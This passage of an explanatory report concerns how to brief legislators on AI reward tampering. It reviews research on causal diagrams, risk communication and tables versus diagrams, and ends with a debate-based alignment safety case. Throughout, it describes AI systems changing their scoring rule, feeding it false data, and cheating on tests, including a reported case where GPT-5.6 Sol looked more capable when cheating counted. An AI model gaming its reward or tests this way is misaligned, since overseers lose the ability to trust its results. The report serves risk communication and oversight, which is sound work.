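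However, showing more branches can make a risk seem greater. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who tries to show that burying nuclear waste in a salt bed is safe by going through all the ways the waste could escape and explaining how unlikely each one is. The audience might conclude that far more could go wrong than they had realised. A full diagram of how AI systems could tamper with their rewards might alarm a committee in the same way, even if most of the routes were very unlikely.

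### Gaps that people notice

People do notice some omissions. Kleinberg, Alay and Marsh (2022), in *Absence Makes the Trust in Causal Models Grow Stronger*, showed people causal diagrams of topics such as how hair turns grey. People trusted a diagram less if it left out a cause they expected to see, but rated it higher if it left out a little-known cause. In a second experiment, the researchers could remove parts of a causal path without lowering people's opinion of the diagram.

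It makes sense that people object only to gaps they can recognise. *Causal information changes how we reason*, the 2025 study of weight, savings and diabetes, points out that its result on trust depended on the topics being familiar, because people who know nothing about a subject don't know what else a diagram could have included. Its participants' comments fit this explanation. On the savings question, one complained that "like other charts the information isn't complete", because it didn't cover how much risk the investor wanted to take. On a harder question, about a woman with diabetes who feels shaky after a run, a third of the comments came from people who said they relied on the information because they knew little about the subject.

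This doesn't fully explain the car experiment, since the mechanics knew that cars have ignition systems. But the two studies measured different things. Someone can distrust an incomplete diagram and still underestimate the causes it leaves out, because distrusting the diagram doesn't give them an estimate of what is missing.

Most members of the committee would know that companies have deadlines and competitors, so they might well notice that the tampering diagram has no box for developers, and trust it less. They would be less likely to notice that it has no route through false data, and given these results, that omission could even make the diagram seem more trustworthy. An analyst who wanted good ratings would include only what the committee already knew, although the unfamiliar parts may be the main reason to hold a briefing.

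### Feeling that one understands

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write out how the devices work. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the devices. Rozenblit and Keil called the original overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. They attributed it partly to people confusing what they can work out while looking at an object with what they actually know.

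A diagram could easily produce the same confusion. A committee member who can follow the arrow from the AI system to the scoring rule may feel they understand tampering, but the arrow doesn't show how the system would gain access to the rule, who would find out, or what they would do about it.

Adding those steps to the diagram might not remove the illusion. In a review of earlier research, Romy Müller's *Treating symptoms or root causes* reports that people tend to prefer explanations that spell out a mechanism, and that the extra detail can make them feel they understand more. But it also cites studies from 2016 and 2023 in which such detail gave people a false sense of understanding. Most of the research Müller reviews on the preference for mechanisms used verbal explanations instead of diagrams. Added detail can also make a causal connection seem weaker or less certain. Müller cites a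 2021 study suggesting that this may happen because people mistake the added steps for new variables between the cause and its effect.

People are often overconfident even when no diagram is involved. In experiments that Slovic and colleagues describe, people had to choose the more frequent of two causes of death and give the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time, not the 99% those odds imply. Nearly a third gave odds of more than 50 to 1 that homicides are more common than suicides, which was false. Many were confident enough to bet on their answers and lost money, which the researchers gave back.

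The researchers then gave a new group a 20-minute lecture on probability, how to express doubt as odds and how well confidence should match accuracy. These people gave extreme odds less often, but when they gave odds of at least 50 to 1 they were right only 83% of the time. Slovic and colleagues think a key reason for overconfidence is that people don't realise how shaky the assumptions behind their knowledge are. If so, a diagram could reduce overconfidence by showing people those assumptions. The four-box diagram leaves out monitoring and deployment, so it doesn't show assumptions about either.

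Rozenblit and Keil's procedure would be easy to adapt for a briefing. After looking at the diagram, committee members could rate their understanding, explain from memory how a system might tamper with its score without being caught, and then rate themselves again. Anyone who tried to explain how the system avoids being caught would soon have to mention monitoring. The exercise could show them that they don't know how monitoring works, though it wouldn't teach them.

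### Explanations that seem complete

Some explanations also seem more complete than others because of the way their causes are connected. In *How people detect incomplete explanations*, Korman and Khemlani (2018) asked online workers to imagine they were teachers marking students' explanations. The explanations were about invented things, such as a factory device called a Zindo, so nobody could know what was missing. One was that releasing a valve makes the Zindo engage a pump, and that engaging the pump makes it narrow an aperture. Participants rated each explanation from 1 (definitely incomplete) to 5 (definitely complete).

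| Form of explanation | First experiment (51 people) | Second experiment (50 people) |
|---|---|---|
| A causes B, and B causes C | 3.56 | 3.26 |
| A and B each cause C | 3.02 | 2.83 |
| A causes both B and C | 2.84 | 2.64 |
| A causes C | 2.71 | – |

People rated the two-step chain as the most complete both times, although the forms in the next two rows also contain two causal links. Korman and Khemlani's theory is that people understand an explanation by imagining how events could unfold. People can picture a chain as a single sequence, but they must keep two possibilities in mind when two causes each lead to the same effect. The low rating for "A causes C" didn't fit the theory, and the researchers concluded that an explanation with one cause and no intermediate step also seems incomplete.

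*New theory on explanatory completeness* summarises a 2020 paper that tested explanations with a gap in them, such as "A causes X and B causes C". In four experiments, people judged these explanations less complete than a connected chain. So people can detect a gap if it breaks up the explanation they are reading.

The tampering diagram doesn't have that kind of gap. The route from the system through the scoring rule to the score is a two-step chain, the form that people rated as most complete, and nothing the diagram leaves out is a link in that chain. If an analyst added the pressure to deploy as a separate cause of tampering, the explanation would become more complete but might seem less so, and people tend to think less of explanations that seem incomplete. Korman and Khemlani cite a 2017 study of everyday explanations in which how incomplete an explanation seemed was closely related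 to how good people thought it was, with a correlation of −0.65.

These differences are fairly small, about half a point on a five-point scale, and the experiments used sentences instead of diagrams. A diagram that joins several causes might make them easier to imagine together. In that case, the fuller tampering diagram might not seem incomplete, but nobody appears to have compared the two.

### Do scientific-looking pictures persuade?

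People might also believe a diagram simply because it looks scientific. The best-known evidence for this comes from Aner Tal and Brian Wansink, who reported in 2014 that trivial graphs made people more likely to believe that a drug worked. They thought this happened because people associate graphs with science. If the same is true of causal diagrams, the circles and arrows of a CID could make a weak argument more convincing than it should be.

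The finding now has little support. Kosara and Haroz (2018), in *Skipping the Replication Crisis in Visualization*, describe the study as apparently "deeply flawed, if not outright fraudulent", and note that other work by one of its authors, Wansink, had been retracted under suspicion of fraud. Those retractions are a good reason not to rely on this result unless other researchers can reproduce it, though they don't prove it false.

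Dragicevic and Jansen (2018), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts*, tried to reproduce the original findings in four experiments on two crowdsourcing platforms, and couldn't. They also tested a less worrying explanation, that the chart helped people judge how well the drug worked. According to Aviz's page of materials for the experiments, also titled *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts*, the chart seems to have promoted understanding. FORRT's *Blinded with science*, an entry in a database of replications, lists theirs as the only replication attempt and records it as a failure.

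A similar claim about brain scans also failed to replicate in a later experiment. David McCabe and Alan Castel reported that pictures of brains made scientific claims more convincing, and other researchers cited their study about 40 times a year. According to Lumen Learning's textbook chapter *The Replication Crisis*, psychologists in New Zealand then repeated the experiment with 197 people and found no sign that the picture affected their judgements.

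All these experiments used data charts or pictures of brains, so they can't show whether a causal diagram would persuade people by its appearance. A chart of drug trial results can help people judge the drug, but a CID contains no data, so it can't give a committee similar evidence about how likely tampering is. The diagram might help the committee understand the argument, or it might only look technical.

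In the experiments on choices, text and diagrams had much the same effect on accuracy. This is some indirect evidence that people don't strongly defer to diagrams just because they are diagrams, since they would then probably have followed them more closely than the text. But the experiments scored people's choices and didn't measure how much the format changed their beliefs.

A direct test would give some officials the tampering diagram in formal notation, others the same diagram as a rough sketch, and others the same claims in prose. It could include a version with an obviously weak argument, where persuasion by appearance would do the most harm. Until someone runs such a test, there is much better reason to worry that the committee will forget about developers and monitoring than that it will be persuaded by the diagram's appearance.

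## Influence diagrams in risk communication

A committee may forget about monitoring and developers if it sees a small diagram of reward tampering, but it may not find the part it needs in a large one. One solution is to draw the large diagram but not show it to the committee. M. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman developed a method of this kind in the early 1990s, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University. They called it the mental models approach, where a mental model is a person's own beliefs about how a risk arises and what would reduce it.

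In this method, the influence diagram is mainly for the communicator, who uses it to decide what to ask people and what to tell them. The audience usually gets only a brochure in plain language. If the brochure works, that is some evidence that the diagram helped the communicator, but not that readers would have understood the diagram.

### From an expert diagram to a tested message

Accounts of the method divide it into four or five steps. In *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (2023), an essay in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, Kara Morgan and Fischhoff start with the audience's decision. A team asks people about their goals and options, then asks scientists for relevant knowledge and puts it into an influence diagram. For radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the soil, the diagram covers how people come into contact with the gas,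 what it does to them, and how they can detect and reduce it.

An arrow in these diagrams can have a weaker meaning than an arrow in a CID. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff say that an arrow means that knowing one factor, such as age, should change a prediction of another, such as severe COVID-19. By that rule, the lawn diagram could have an arrow from the sprinkler to the rain, although the sprinkler doesn't affect the weather. A team that wants to advise people what to do must therefore check that its arrows are causal as well as predictive.

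The second step is to interview members of the audience. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001) write in *Mental Models Interviews* that the expert diagram must be largely finished by then, because it determines which topics to cover, but that interviewers should impose as few of other people's ideas and terms as possible. In *Risk Perception, Communication, and Management*, Bostrom (1994) describes a radon interview that opened with "Tell me what you know about radon and any risks it poses." The interviewer asked only later about where radon comes from, what harm it does, and how to test for it and reduce it.

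The researchers then coded the answers. They recorded statements that matched something in the expert diagram on the diagram itself and put the rest on a separate list. Parts of the diagram that few people mentioned indicated possible gaps in their knowledge, and the separate list contained possible misconceptions.

Interviews are better at showing which beliefs exist than how common they are, so the third step is a survey of a larger group. In the radon survey, people marked statements as true, maybe true, don't know, maybe false or false. One statement was that some radon comes from rotting garbage, a belief that had come up in the interviews.

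Researchers might not think to ask about such a belief otherwise. *Informing public perceptions about climate change* (Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin, 2017) gives a similar example. Interviews in the 1990s showed that people thought anything good for the environment, such as recycling, would help against climate change. A later survey found the same confusion in a larger group, but the researchers probably would not have asked about it without the interviews.

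The fourth step is to write the message, which should cover what people need to know and don't already know. According to *Our Mental Models Approach*, another chapter of the 2001 book, communicators often break this rule by asking technical experts what the public should hear. A later chapter, *Development and Evaluation of Communications*, points out that the interviews and survey usually reveal more gaps than a short message can fill. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin would prioritize the common misunderstandings that affect what people do.

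Finally, the team tests the message. Members of the audience read a draft aloud and say what they think as they go. The experts check that the simpler wording is still accurate. This may take several rounds. The team can then run a trial that randomly assigns people to receive the new message or something else.

### What people believed about radon

Radon was a good test of the method because experts and the public disagreed sharply about it. In a 1987 study by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), experts ranked indoor radon at the top of 31 environmental problems, together with workers' exposure to chemicals. In opinion polls, the public ranked radon at or near the bottom of a list of 25.

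Bostrom reports how many interviewees mentioned each of these effects and related beliefs:

| Belief about radon | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| It causes cancer | 63% |
| It affects plants | 58% |
| It contaminates blood | 38% |
| It causes breast cancer | 29% |
| It contaminates things in general | 25% |
| It comes from garbage | 21% |
| It contaminates water | 21% |
| It causes lung cancer | 21% |
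| Its effects depend on smoking | 21% |

These percentages are based on only 24 people, so they are rough. Most interviewees knew that radon was linked to cancer, but more of them named breast cancer than lung cancer, the kind radon causes. A survey that asked only whether radon causes cancer would have made the public look fairly well informed.

The gaps in interviewees' knowledge mattered as much as their errors. Most interviewees knew something about how people are exposed to radon, but half didn't mention any way to reduce radon, even when the interviewer asked directly. A fifth still hadn't mentioned one after a further task with photographs.

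Some of the errors also seemed to depend on not knowing that radon decays into other substances within days. People who didn't mention this tended to believe that radon contaminates things. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff write that people thought of radon in the home as a long-lasting contaminant, like the toxic material at a waste site, when the problem is easy to fix. Someone who thinks the whole house is permanently contaminated has little reason to pay for a repair, so a brochure should mention radioactive decay, even though it might seem like a minor detail to a physicist.

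A radon brochure doesn't need to include all the physics. Bostrom notes that knowing lead is one of radon's decay products won't help anyone reduce the radon in their home. The expert diagram helps separate facts that affect a decision from facts that don't.

### The new brochures and the official one

The team wrote two brochures based on the expert diagram and compared them with one the EPA had distributed widely. *Designing Risk Communications* (Atman, Bostrom and colleagues, 1994) analysed the texts themselves. All three brochures contained roughly the same expert facts, but the new ones did better on other criteria for content, structure and organisation.

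The second study, *Evaluating Risk Communications* (Bostrom, Atman and colleagues, 1994), tested the brochures on undergraduates, randomly assigning each to a brochure or an unrelated task. The tests included 58 true-or-false statements, multiple-choice questions, recall, problem solving and thinking aloud. The new brochures did better on knowledge and drew more favourable comments, according to *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, a review of research published up to early 2014.

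Since the facts were much the same, the new brochures probably did better mainly because of their emphasis and arrangement. That is encouraging for anyone planning a briefing with a CID. But the new brochures drew on interviews as well as the diagram, so the comparison can't show how much the diagram contributed. The same team also drew the diagram, wrote the brochures and set the test. According to the review, such tests tend to favour the researchers' own message because they may ask about things that only that message covers.

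### How often researchers test the messages

The review found more than 100 papers that used the mental models approach, but only 12 that tested a message based on it. Most of the others stopped after studying what people believed. Eight of the 12 compared the message with some kind of control, and only four tested it on the people it was meant for. Five assigned people at random:

| Subject | Compared with | Effect on knowledge | Other effects |
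|---|---|---|---|
| Radon | A brochure; an unrelated task | Better | More favourable comments |
| Mobile phone masts | A text about a Swiss abbey; a newspaper article | Better | Choices of mast sites relied more on evidence |
| Animal-to-human transplants | Other formats of the same message | Better in some formats | No format was easier to process |
| Sexually transmitted disease | A book; a brochure | No difference | Fewer infections |
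| Contraceptive pills | A brochure | No difference | No difference in attitudes or intentions |

The review's abstract reports that all 12 studies found at least some benefit, but the table in the review shows no advantage on any measure for the brochure about contraceptive pills. In that study, knowledge rose about equally among readers of both brochures. Studies on three topics compared the message with other material on the same topic, and the message produced better knowledge only for radon. (The newspaper article about phone masts may also have been on the same topic, but it wasn't written to teach people about them.) So the approach seems to produce good messages, but there is less evidence that they are better than other good messages.

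The study of sexually transmitted disease had the most important result. Adolescent girls either watched an interactive video based on the approach or read a book or brochure. They all learned about the same amount, but over six months those who read were twice as likely to be diagnosed with a disease as those who watched the video. A test of knowledge alone would have missed this benefit. The book contained the same information as the video, so the benefit may have come from the video format rather than the expert diagram.

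The subject in the review closest to AI policy is probably nuclear power in space, because individuals can't do much about either risk. The space nuclear power study didn't assign people at random. Its brochure improved knowledge but had no more effect on attitudes than the comparison material. If the aim is to help officials decide for themselves, a message could still succeed without changing their support for regulation.

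In the study of animal-to-human transplants, people understood more from a graphic, with or without text, than from text alone. The review contrasts this with a study of carbon capture, in which graphics weren't enough to correct misunderstandings. Neither result settles whether a formal influence diagram would help, since a graphic can be much simpler than one.

This was a scoping review, which is quicker and less thorough than a systematic one. Its lead author screened the studies in discussion with colleagues. Studies that found no benefit may never have been published. All seven American studies had at least one of the method's inventors as an author, although their results were not noticeably better than those of the other studies.

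### Objections and replies

One objection to the method is that it treats the experts' beliefs as the standard. Bostrom acknowledges in *Risk Perceptions* (1997) that expert assessments contain value judgements and that experts often disagree. Life scientists rate nuclear power as riskier than other scientists do, and university scientists rate it as riskier than those who work as business consultants. An alignment researcher at an AI company and one at a campaign group might also draw different diagrams of reward tampering. A survey based on either diagram would then count some of the other researcher's beliefs as mistakes.

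Practitioners reply that the expert panel should include people with opposing views, and that its members should be able to speak confidentially. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff add that the interviews can correct the expert diagram. In Kenya, for example, experts wanted to know why farmers rejected a chemical dip for disinfecting poultry carcasses. They hadn't realised that consumers were afraid of the chemicals and didn't want to buy the treated meat. When the interviews reveal a missing factor like this, the team adds it to the diagram and, if necessary, recruits someone who understands it.

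These answers are good when the experts have missed a fact but less convincing when people disagree about values. Bostrom writes that it isn't always easy to tell a misconception from a disagreement. An official who says the real problem is competition between AI companies may understand reward tampering well but care more about its commercial causes. Adding competition to the diagram would acknowledge this view but wouldn't determine how much weight it deserves. In her 1994 paper, Bostrom argues that education alone can't resolve such controversies and that the public should take part in choosing what to do.

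Bostrom points out that causal accounts are necessary for policy but can't show which of two real risks is more serious. So officials would need more than a diagram, even one that everyone accepted. Bostrom also warns that correcting people's beliefs can cause undue worry if they learn how bad a risk is but not how to control it. A briefing on reward tampering should therefore include some evidence of how often it happens, as well as what might prevent it.

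The method is also slow. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin recommend interviewing people until they stop raising new ideas, which typically takes 10 to 15 interviews of 30 to 90 minutes each. The team then has to transcribe and code 5 to 22.5 hours of conversation before moving on to the survey, the drafts and the trial. *The Limits of Science Communication?* (2023), a reply to Kara Morgan and Fischhoff in the same magazine by a researcher at Harvard's school of public health, objects that such close engagement is unusual and can't scale to the general public or to global risks.

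This objection is weaker for a legislative committee, a small audience with a definite decision to make. But busy people are hard to recruit. In one of the reviewed studies, only 7% to 12% of the small companies sent surveys about chemical risks replied, and legislators may be no easier to reach. A diagram of AI risk may also go out of date before the team has finished, though updating it should take less work than starting again.

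The usual shortcut is to ask an experienced communicator what to say, and Bostrom describes a case where this worked badly. Three leading specialists wrote a handbook for chemical plant managers on how to compare risks. It included 14 sample paragraphs, which the specialists ranked from very acceptable to very unacceptable. When other researchers showed the paragraphs to four groups of people, the groups' ratings did not correlate with the specialists' predictions. This is a good reason to test a message on its audience, even if there is no time for the rest of the method.

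### A sketch for reward tampering

The following sketch shows how the method could work for reward tampering. The lay beliefs in it are guesses and aren't based on interviews. A poll of how worried people are about AI couldn't replace interviews, because two people can be equally worried for different reasons and want different remedies.

Suppose a committee is choosing between three measures: isolating the reward function, paying for outside audits, and requiring developers to change how they train their systems. A short expert diagram might contain these links:

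- isolation → the system's access to its scoring rule → tampering
- a change in training → how much tampering would pay → tampering
- the system's access to the data that the rule receives → tampering
- outside audits → monitoring → harm
- pressure to release the system early → monitoring → harm
- tampering → harm

This diagram includes the monitoring and commercial pressure that the four-box briefing diagram left out. It has more nodes than most officials would want to study, but they won't see it. It also assumes there should be no arrow from isolation to the system's access to data, which the experts should check before the team writes anything.

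The interviews could then look for three beliefs in particular:

| Possible belief | What the expert account says instead | Choice it might lead to |
|---|---|---|
| A system would tamper only if it were hostile or wanted to survive | It may tamper because this pays more than honest work | Trusting any system that seems friendly |
| Software does only what its programmers wrote, so only a hacker could change the rule | A system with enough access could change the rule itself | Protecting the rule only from outsiders |
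| A system that cheats would get poor test results | Cheating can make the results look better | Accepting high scores as evidence of safety |

The third belief would be especially misleading in a case like METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, where the model looked far more capable if cheating counted as success. The interview should not suggest any of these beliefs to the official. It could go from general to specific questions, as the radon interview did:

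1. "Tell me what you know about how an AI system could go wrong, and any risks that poses."
2. "You mentioned [the official's own example]. How would that come about?"
3. "How do developers tell whether a system is doing what they want?"
4. "Could the system affect that in any way? Why might it do so?"
5. "If it did, how would anyone find out?"
6. "What could a legislature do about it, and what would that change?"

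The first two questions don't mention scores or tampering, so an official who brings up either one at that point does so unprompted. If someone answers the fifth question with "The company would see that the results looked wrong," the coder would record this under monitoring and note the assumption that cheating makes the results look worse. A survey of legislators' staff could then ask whether it is true that "an AI system with a higher score has done its task better".

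If all three beliefs turned out to be common, the message might read:

"Developers train AI systems to get a high score. If a system can change the scoring rule, or feed it false data, the score can rise even though the work isn't done. The system doesn't have to be hostile to do this, and good test results don't rule this out. Keeping the rule on a separate computer makes it harder to change, but the system may still be able to falsify the data. Outside auditors can check the work itself as well as the score."

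Officials' staff could read the new message aloud and say what they found unclear, and alignment researchers with different views could check it for accuracy. A trial could then compare it with an explanation that a government body has already published, using questions written by someone outside the team. A third group could get the new message with the four-box diagram, to test whether the diagram adds anything to prose that the writers have already tested on its readers.

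## Trials with diagrams of software agents, security risks and safety arguments

The published trials closest in subject to the four-box diagram of reward tampering used diagrams of game-playing AI agents and of computer security. Most readers were students, online volunteers or experienced gamers, so these trials resemble an alignment briefing more in subject than in audience.

### Predicting what an agent will do

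Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, used a causal model to explain an agent that chose among four actions in a simplified version of the war game StarCraft II. They drew a graph of how nine features of the game, such as the number of barracks, affect one another, and labelled each arrow with the action that produces the effect. They then estimated the size of the effects from the agent's experience in training.

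The software explains an action by following the arrows from the action to the agent's goals and turning the first and last links into a sentence. If someone asks why the agent didn't build barracks, the software generates the answer that building a supply depot was more desirable, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

The researchers recruited 120 people online, split them into four groups of 30 and showed them clips of the game. One group got no explanations. Another got explanations of which features each action was likely to increase, illustrated with a graph. The other two groups got causal explanations, shown as text beside the relevant part of the causal graph, and one of these two groups had a more detailed graph. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. A correct prediction earned two points and "I don't know" earned one.

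| Explanation | Average score out of 16 | Correct predictions out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 | 5.5 |
| Causal, more detailed | 10.20 | 5.1 |
| Relevant features only | 8.97 | 4.5 |
| None | 8.53 | 4.2 |

The simpler causal explanations led to significantly better predictions than relevant features or no explanation, but the detailed ones did not. The scores out of 16 overstate how well everyone predicted, since a person who always answered "I don't know" would have got 8. The right-hand column comes from a stricter analysis that gave no points for that answer, and the gain there was little more than one prediction in eight.

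People also found the simpler causal explanations more complete, sufficient and satisfying than explanations about relevant features, by 0.7 to 1 point on a five-point scale. But they did not rate their understanding of the agent or their trust in it significantly higher. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may need more interaction, or that their agent was "simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". If the agent did play badly, low trust was the right response, and an explanation that raised trust would have done harm.

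The trial can't show how much the graph contributed, because both causal groups saw it together with the text. The group that learned about relevant features had a graph too. Only the causal explanations connected each action to the agent's goals, and a sentence can do that without a picture. For reward tampering, such a sentence would be "The system changed the scoring rule because this raised its score."

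The agent is also dated now. It had so few actions that researchers could draw its graph by hand. An agent that writes and runs its own code can do many more things, so someone would first have to decide which of them to include as nodes.

### Newer studies of causal explanations

In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) built software that works out the arrows from recordings of an agent's play, although experts still choose the nodes. They tested it on another war game, MicroRTS, with eight people who had each played games of this kind for more than seven years. Each node was the number of one type of unit, such as blue barracks or red heavy fighters, and the arrows showed whether more of one unit led to more or fewer of another.

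Participants saw a position from the game and predicted what would happen a few steps later. They got all eight predictions right with a causal graph and four out of eight without one. When they had no graph, they could look back at earlier positions and see numbers that estimated how much each feature mattered. They couldn't look back when they had the graph, so the two conditions differed in more than the graph itself. Zhang and colleagues describe the results as exploratory.

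Even these experts sometimes needed help with the notation. One player was puzzled by a pair of arrows showing that two kinds of blue unit each reduced the number of the other. After a researcher explained them, the player saw that the arrows represented a choice about which unit to produce, "a tradeoff rather than a contradiction". This player knew the subject well and had passed a quiz on the basics of causality, advantages that an official reading a CID would not have.

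Zhang and colleagues also warn that their graphs summarise how the agent behaved in recorded games and do not recover its internal reasoning. A newcomer could easily miss this distinction. Participants rated the graphs above 4 out of 5 on average on every measure of trust, and one said the arrows made them more confident in predicting the agent's next moves. The researchers didn't include a deliberately wrong graph, so the results don't show whether people trusted the graphs because they were accurate or merely because they had arrows.

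Some newer studies measure which explanations people prefer rather than how well they understand them. For example, *From Facts to Foils* (2025) reports a study in which 17 people chose between causal explanations of a smart environment's behaviour and counterfactual ones, which describe what would have had to change for it to behave differently. An official might prefer one diagram of tampering to another without understanding it any better.

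In *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) studied how people combine graphs with text. They gave 240 people the same causal graphs, about school tutoring and monetary policy, with either a direct explanation or a story containing the same facts. Their main analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. The odds of a correct answer were 1.55 times as high with the story, but the margin of error ran from 0.34 to 7.10. A different statistical method did find a significant advantage for the story. All participants saw a graph, so the experiment can't show whether graphs help.

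In a separate study, 24 people could switch freely between the graph, the direct explanation and the story. They used the graph to work out the overall structure, then turned to the text when they were unsure of a direction, didn't know a mechanism or saw several competing paths. The tampering diagram has competing paths and a mechanism that few officials know, which is a good reason to put a short explanation beside it even if the arrows are clear.

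### Why a table can beat a diagram

Security analysts have a task similar to explaining reward tampering. They have to show managers and developers how an attacker could exploit a weakness, what harm would follow and what would prevent it. Labunets, Massacci and colleagues (2017), in *Model Comprehension for Security Risk Assessment*, tested whether a diagram or a table does this better. Their diagrams used CORAS, a notation with icons for elements such as attackers, weaknesses and incidents. Their tables followed a NIST template, with extra columns to cover the same information. The designers of CORAS drew the diagrams, so the comparison is less likely to have been unfair to the diagrams.

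In one study, 69 students in Italy and Brazil each used either a diagram or a table. In another, 83 people in Italy used both, for different scenarios. They had 40 minutes to answer 12 questions about each scenario, and many of the questions had several correct answers.

| Study | Format | Share of people's answers that were correct | Share of the correct answers that people found |
|---|---|---|---|
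| 69 people | Table | 86% | 89% |
| 69 people | Diagram | 80% | 73% |
| 83 people | Table | 92% | 88% |
| 83 people | Diagram | 82% | 68% |

People did better with tables than with diagrams on both measures in both studies. The gap is larger in the last column, so the main problem with the diagrams was that people overlooked correct answers. In the study with 83 people, they missed about a third of the correct answers with a diagram and an eighth with a table. Corter and Mason also found that people who made mistakes with causal diagrams usually left out a route.

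One might expect diagrams to do better on harder questions. Labunets and colleagues measured difficulty by adding up the pieces of information in a question, the relationships between them and the judgements it requires:

difficulty = pieces of information + relationships + judgements.

For one question, people had to find the highest possible consequence for data confidentiality that a cyber criminal or hacker could cause. This question has a difficulty of 6 because it includes three things (data confidentiality, the cyber criminal and the hacker), two relationships (who can cause what, and what it affects) and one judgement (which consequence is highest). The simplest questions had a difficulty of 2. On a scale that combines both measures in the table above, where 1 is perfect, the 83 people averaged 0.93 with tables and 0.76 with diagrams on the simplest questions. On all the others, they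 averaged 0.89 with tables and 0.73 with diagrams, so the gap was about the same.

This is surprising, because a diagram seems well suited to tracing an attack from the hacker to the data. Cognitive fit theory predicts that diagrams show spatial relationships better than tables do. Labunets and colleagues propose that a table can also show some of these relationships if they form a line. Each row of their table described one complete attack, with the attacker, the weakness, the harm and the defence side by side. A reader could look down a column for "hacker" and then read across the row.

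Whoever wrote the table had already traced the chains. This probably explains why diagrams did better in Corter's experiments, where people given text had to join the separate links themselves. The format may matter less than whether the reader or the analyst has to trace the chains.

In the study with 69 people, 64% of those with a table and half of those with a diagram searched or filtered it electronically, so the table's advantage might be smaller on paper.

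The same approach would work for reward tampering:

| How the system raises its score | What it changes | Would isolating the rule prevent this? |
|---|---|---|
| It does the task | The state of the task | No, and nobody wants to prevent it |
| It changes the scoring rule | The rule | Yes, if the isolation works |
| It supplies false data | The data the rule receives | No |

An official who wants to know whether isolation is enough can find the answer in the table's last column. With the diagram, the official would have to imagine removing an arrow and then check which routes remained. But the table covers only the questions its author anticipated. If someone proposes a different safeguard, the author has to add a column, whereas a reader who understands the diagram can work out the effect without help.

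Tables also grow faster than diagrams. Suppose an attack has three stages with three options each, and any option can lead to any option at the next stage. A diagram needs nine nodes and 18 arrows. A table with one row per attack needs 27 rows (3 × 3 × 3), and the reader has to notice when the same weakness appears in many of them. A diagram makes such a weakness obvious because many arrows meet at one node. A table therefore seems suited to looking up facts about a few known routes, and a diagram to finding what many routes share, although Labunets and colleagues did not test the second use separately.

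### Labels, preferences and training

The CORAS diagrams relied on icons, while the table's columns had headings in words. *Graphical vs. Tabular Notations for Risk Models* describes a later experiment that tested whether this difference explained the result, using 61 professionals with an average of nine years' work experience. According to *Model comprehension for security risk assessment*, a summary by the same team, people understood diagrams with text labels better than those with icons alone, but still understood the table best. The labels in the briefing version of the tampering diagram are therefore probably worth the space.

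The advantage of tables seems to apply to reading a finished analysis, not to producing one. Labunets, Massacci and Paci (2017), in *On the equivalence between graphical and tabular representations for security risk assessment*, had students identify threats and security measures using either diagrams or tables. The quality of their work was equivalent with both formats. An alignment team could let its analysts use whichever format they prefer and decide separately which one to show an official.

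People's preferences are a poor guide to choosing between diagrams and text. Labunets and colleagues describe two of their earlier studies in which students did about equally well with visual and textual methods but thought the visual ones more effective. They also cite a 2013 experiment on software requirements by Sharafi and others, in which people were equally accurate with both formats and took considerably longer with diagrams, but still preferred them.

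Training also affects how well people understand diagrams. In a 2012 experiment by Ottensooser and others, everyone understood written descriptions of a business process well, but only students with a good knowledge of the diagram notation understood the diagrams well. This may be the most relevant result for legislators, who can already read prose but would have to learn what the arrows mean.

In a series of experiments by Stålhane and Sindre, people looking for threats to a computer system found more threats involving its internal workings when they had a diagram of the order of events, and more involving its users' behaviour when they had text. A team that used only one format might therefore overlook either tampering with a reward function, which is an internal threat, or pressure on developers to release a system early, which is not.

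Security specialists can also use several other kinds of diagram. An attack tree, which Bruce Schneier proposed in 1999 and modelled on the fault tree, splits an attack into the ways of carrying it out. An attack-defence tree adds countermeasures, and an attack graph shows possible paths through a system. In *A Review of Attack Graph and Attack Tree Visual Syntax*, Lallie, Debattista and Bal (2019) describe such diagrams as popular, but write that people find cyber-attacks hard to understand and need more effective techniques.

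*A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (2025) provides some evidence on readers without much technical training, and its title states the finding. In *Empirical assessment of the perception of graphical threat model acceptability*, Schiele and Gadyatskaya (2025) then compared the acceptability of attack-defence trees, attack graphs and CORAS, because researchers knew little about how acceptable each one is to such readers. But the studies of preferences suggest that people can find a notation acceptable and still misread it.

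### A safety case in boxes and ovals

The diagrams of agents and attacks show what could happen. A CAE diagram shows why someone should believe that a system is safe. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, use one for an imagined AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Its developers train it through debate between two AI systems. In plain words, the main claims are:

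- The agent will not cause unacceptable outcomes.
  - It gives wrong answers no more than a small share of the time.
    - Training has taught it to play the debate game about as well as possible.
    - A system that plays this well is rarely wrong.
    - Continued training during use keeps the error rate low.
  - Errors at this rate cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

In the full diagram, blue ovals contain claims and purple boxes contain evidence, such as proofs or test results. Green parallelograms explain why the items below a claim are enough to support it. Red ovals contain "defeaters", which are possible facts that would undermine the case.

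Someone who has just learned to read a CID could misunderstand this diagram, because its lines mean "supports" rather than "causes". A test result may be evidence that an agent is honest, but it doesn't make the agent honest. The branches also combine differently. In the tampering diagram, either route can raise the score, so blocking one leaves the other open. In the safety case, the top claim needs all its branches, so it loses its support if one fails.

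A reader could therefore find every claim convincing and still be too confident in the conclusion. Four of the claims above have no claims beneath them. If each had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 66% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Buhl and colleagues present each claim as true or false to keep the sketch readable, but say that a real safety case should preferably use probabilities.

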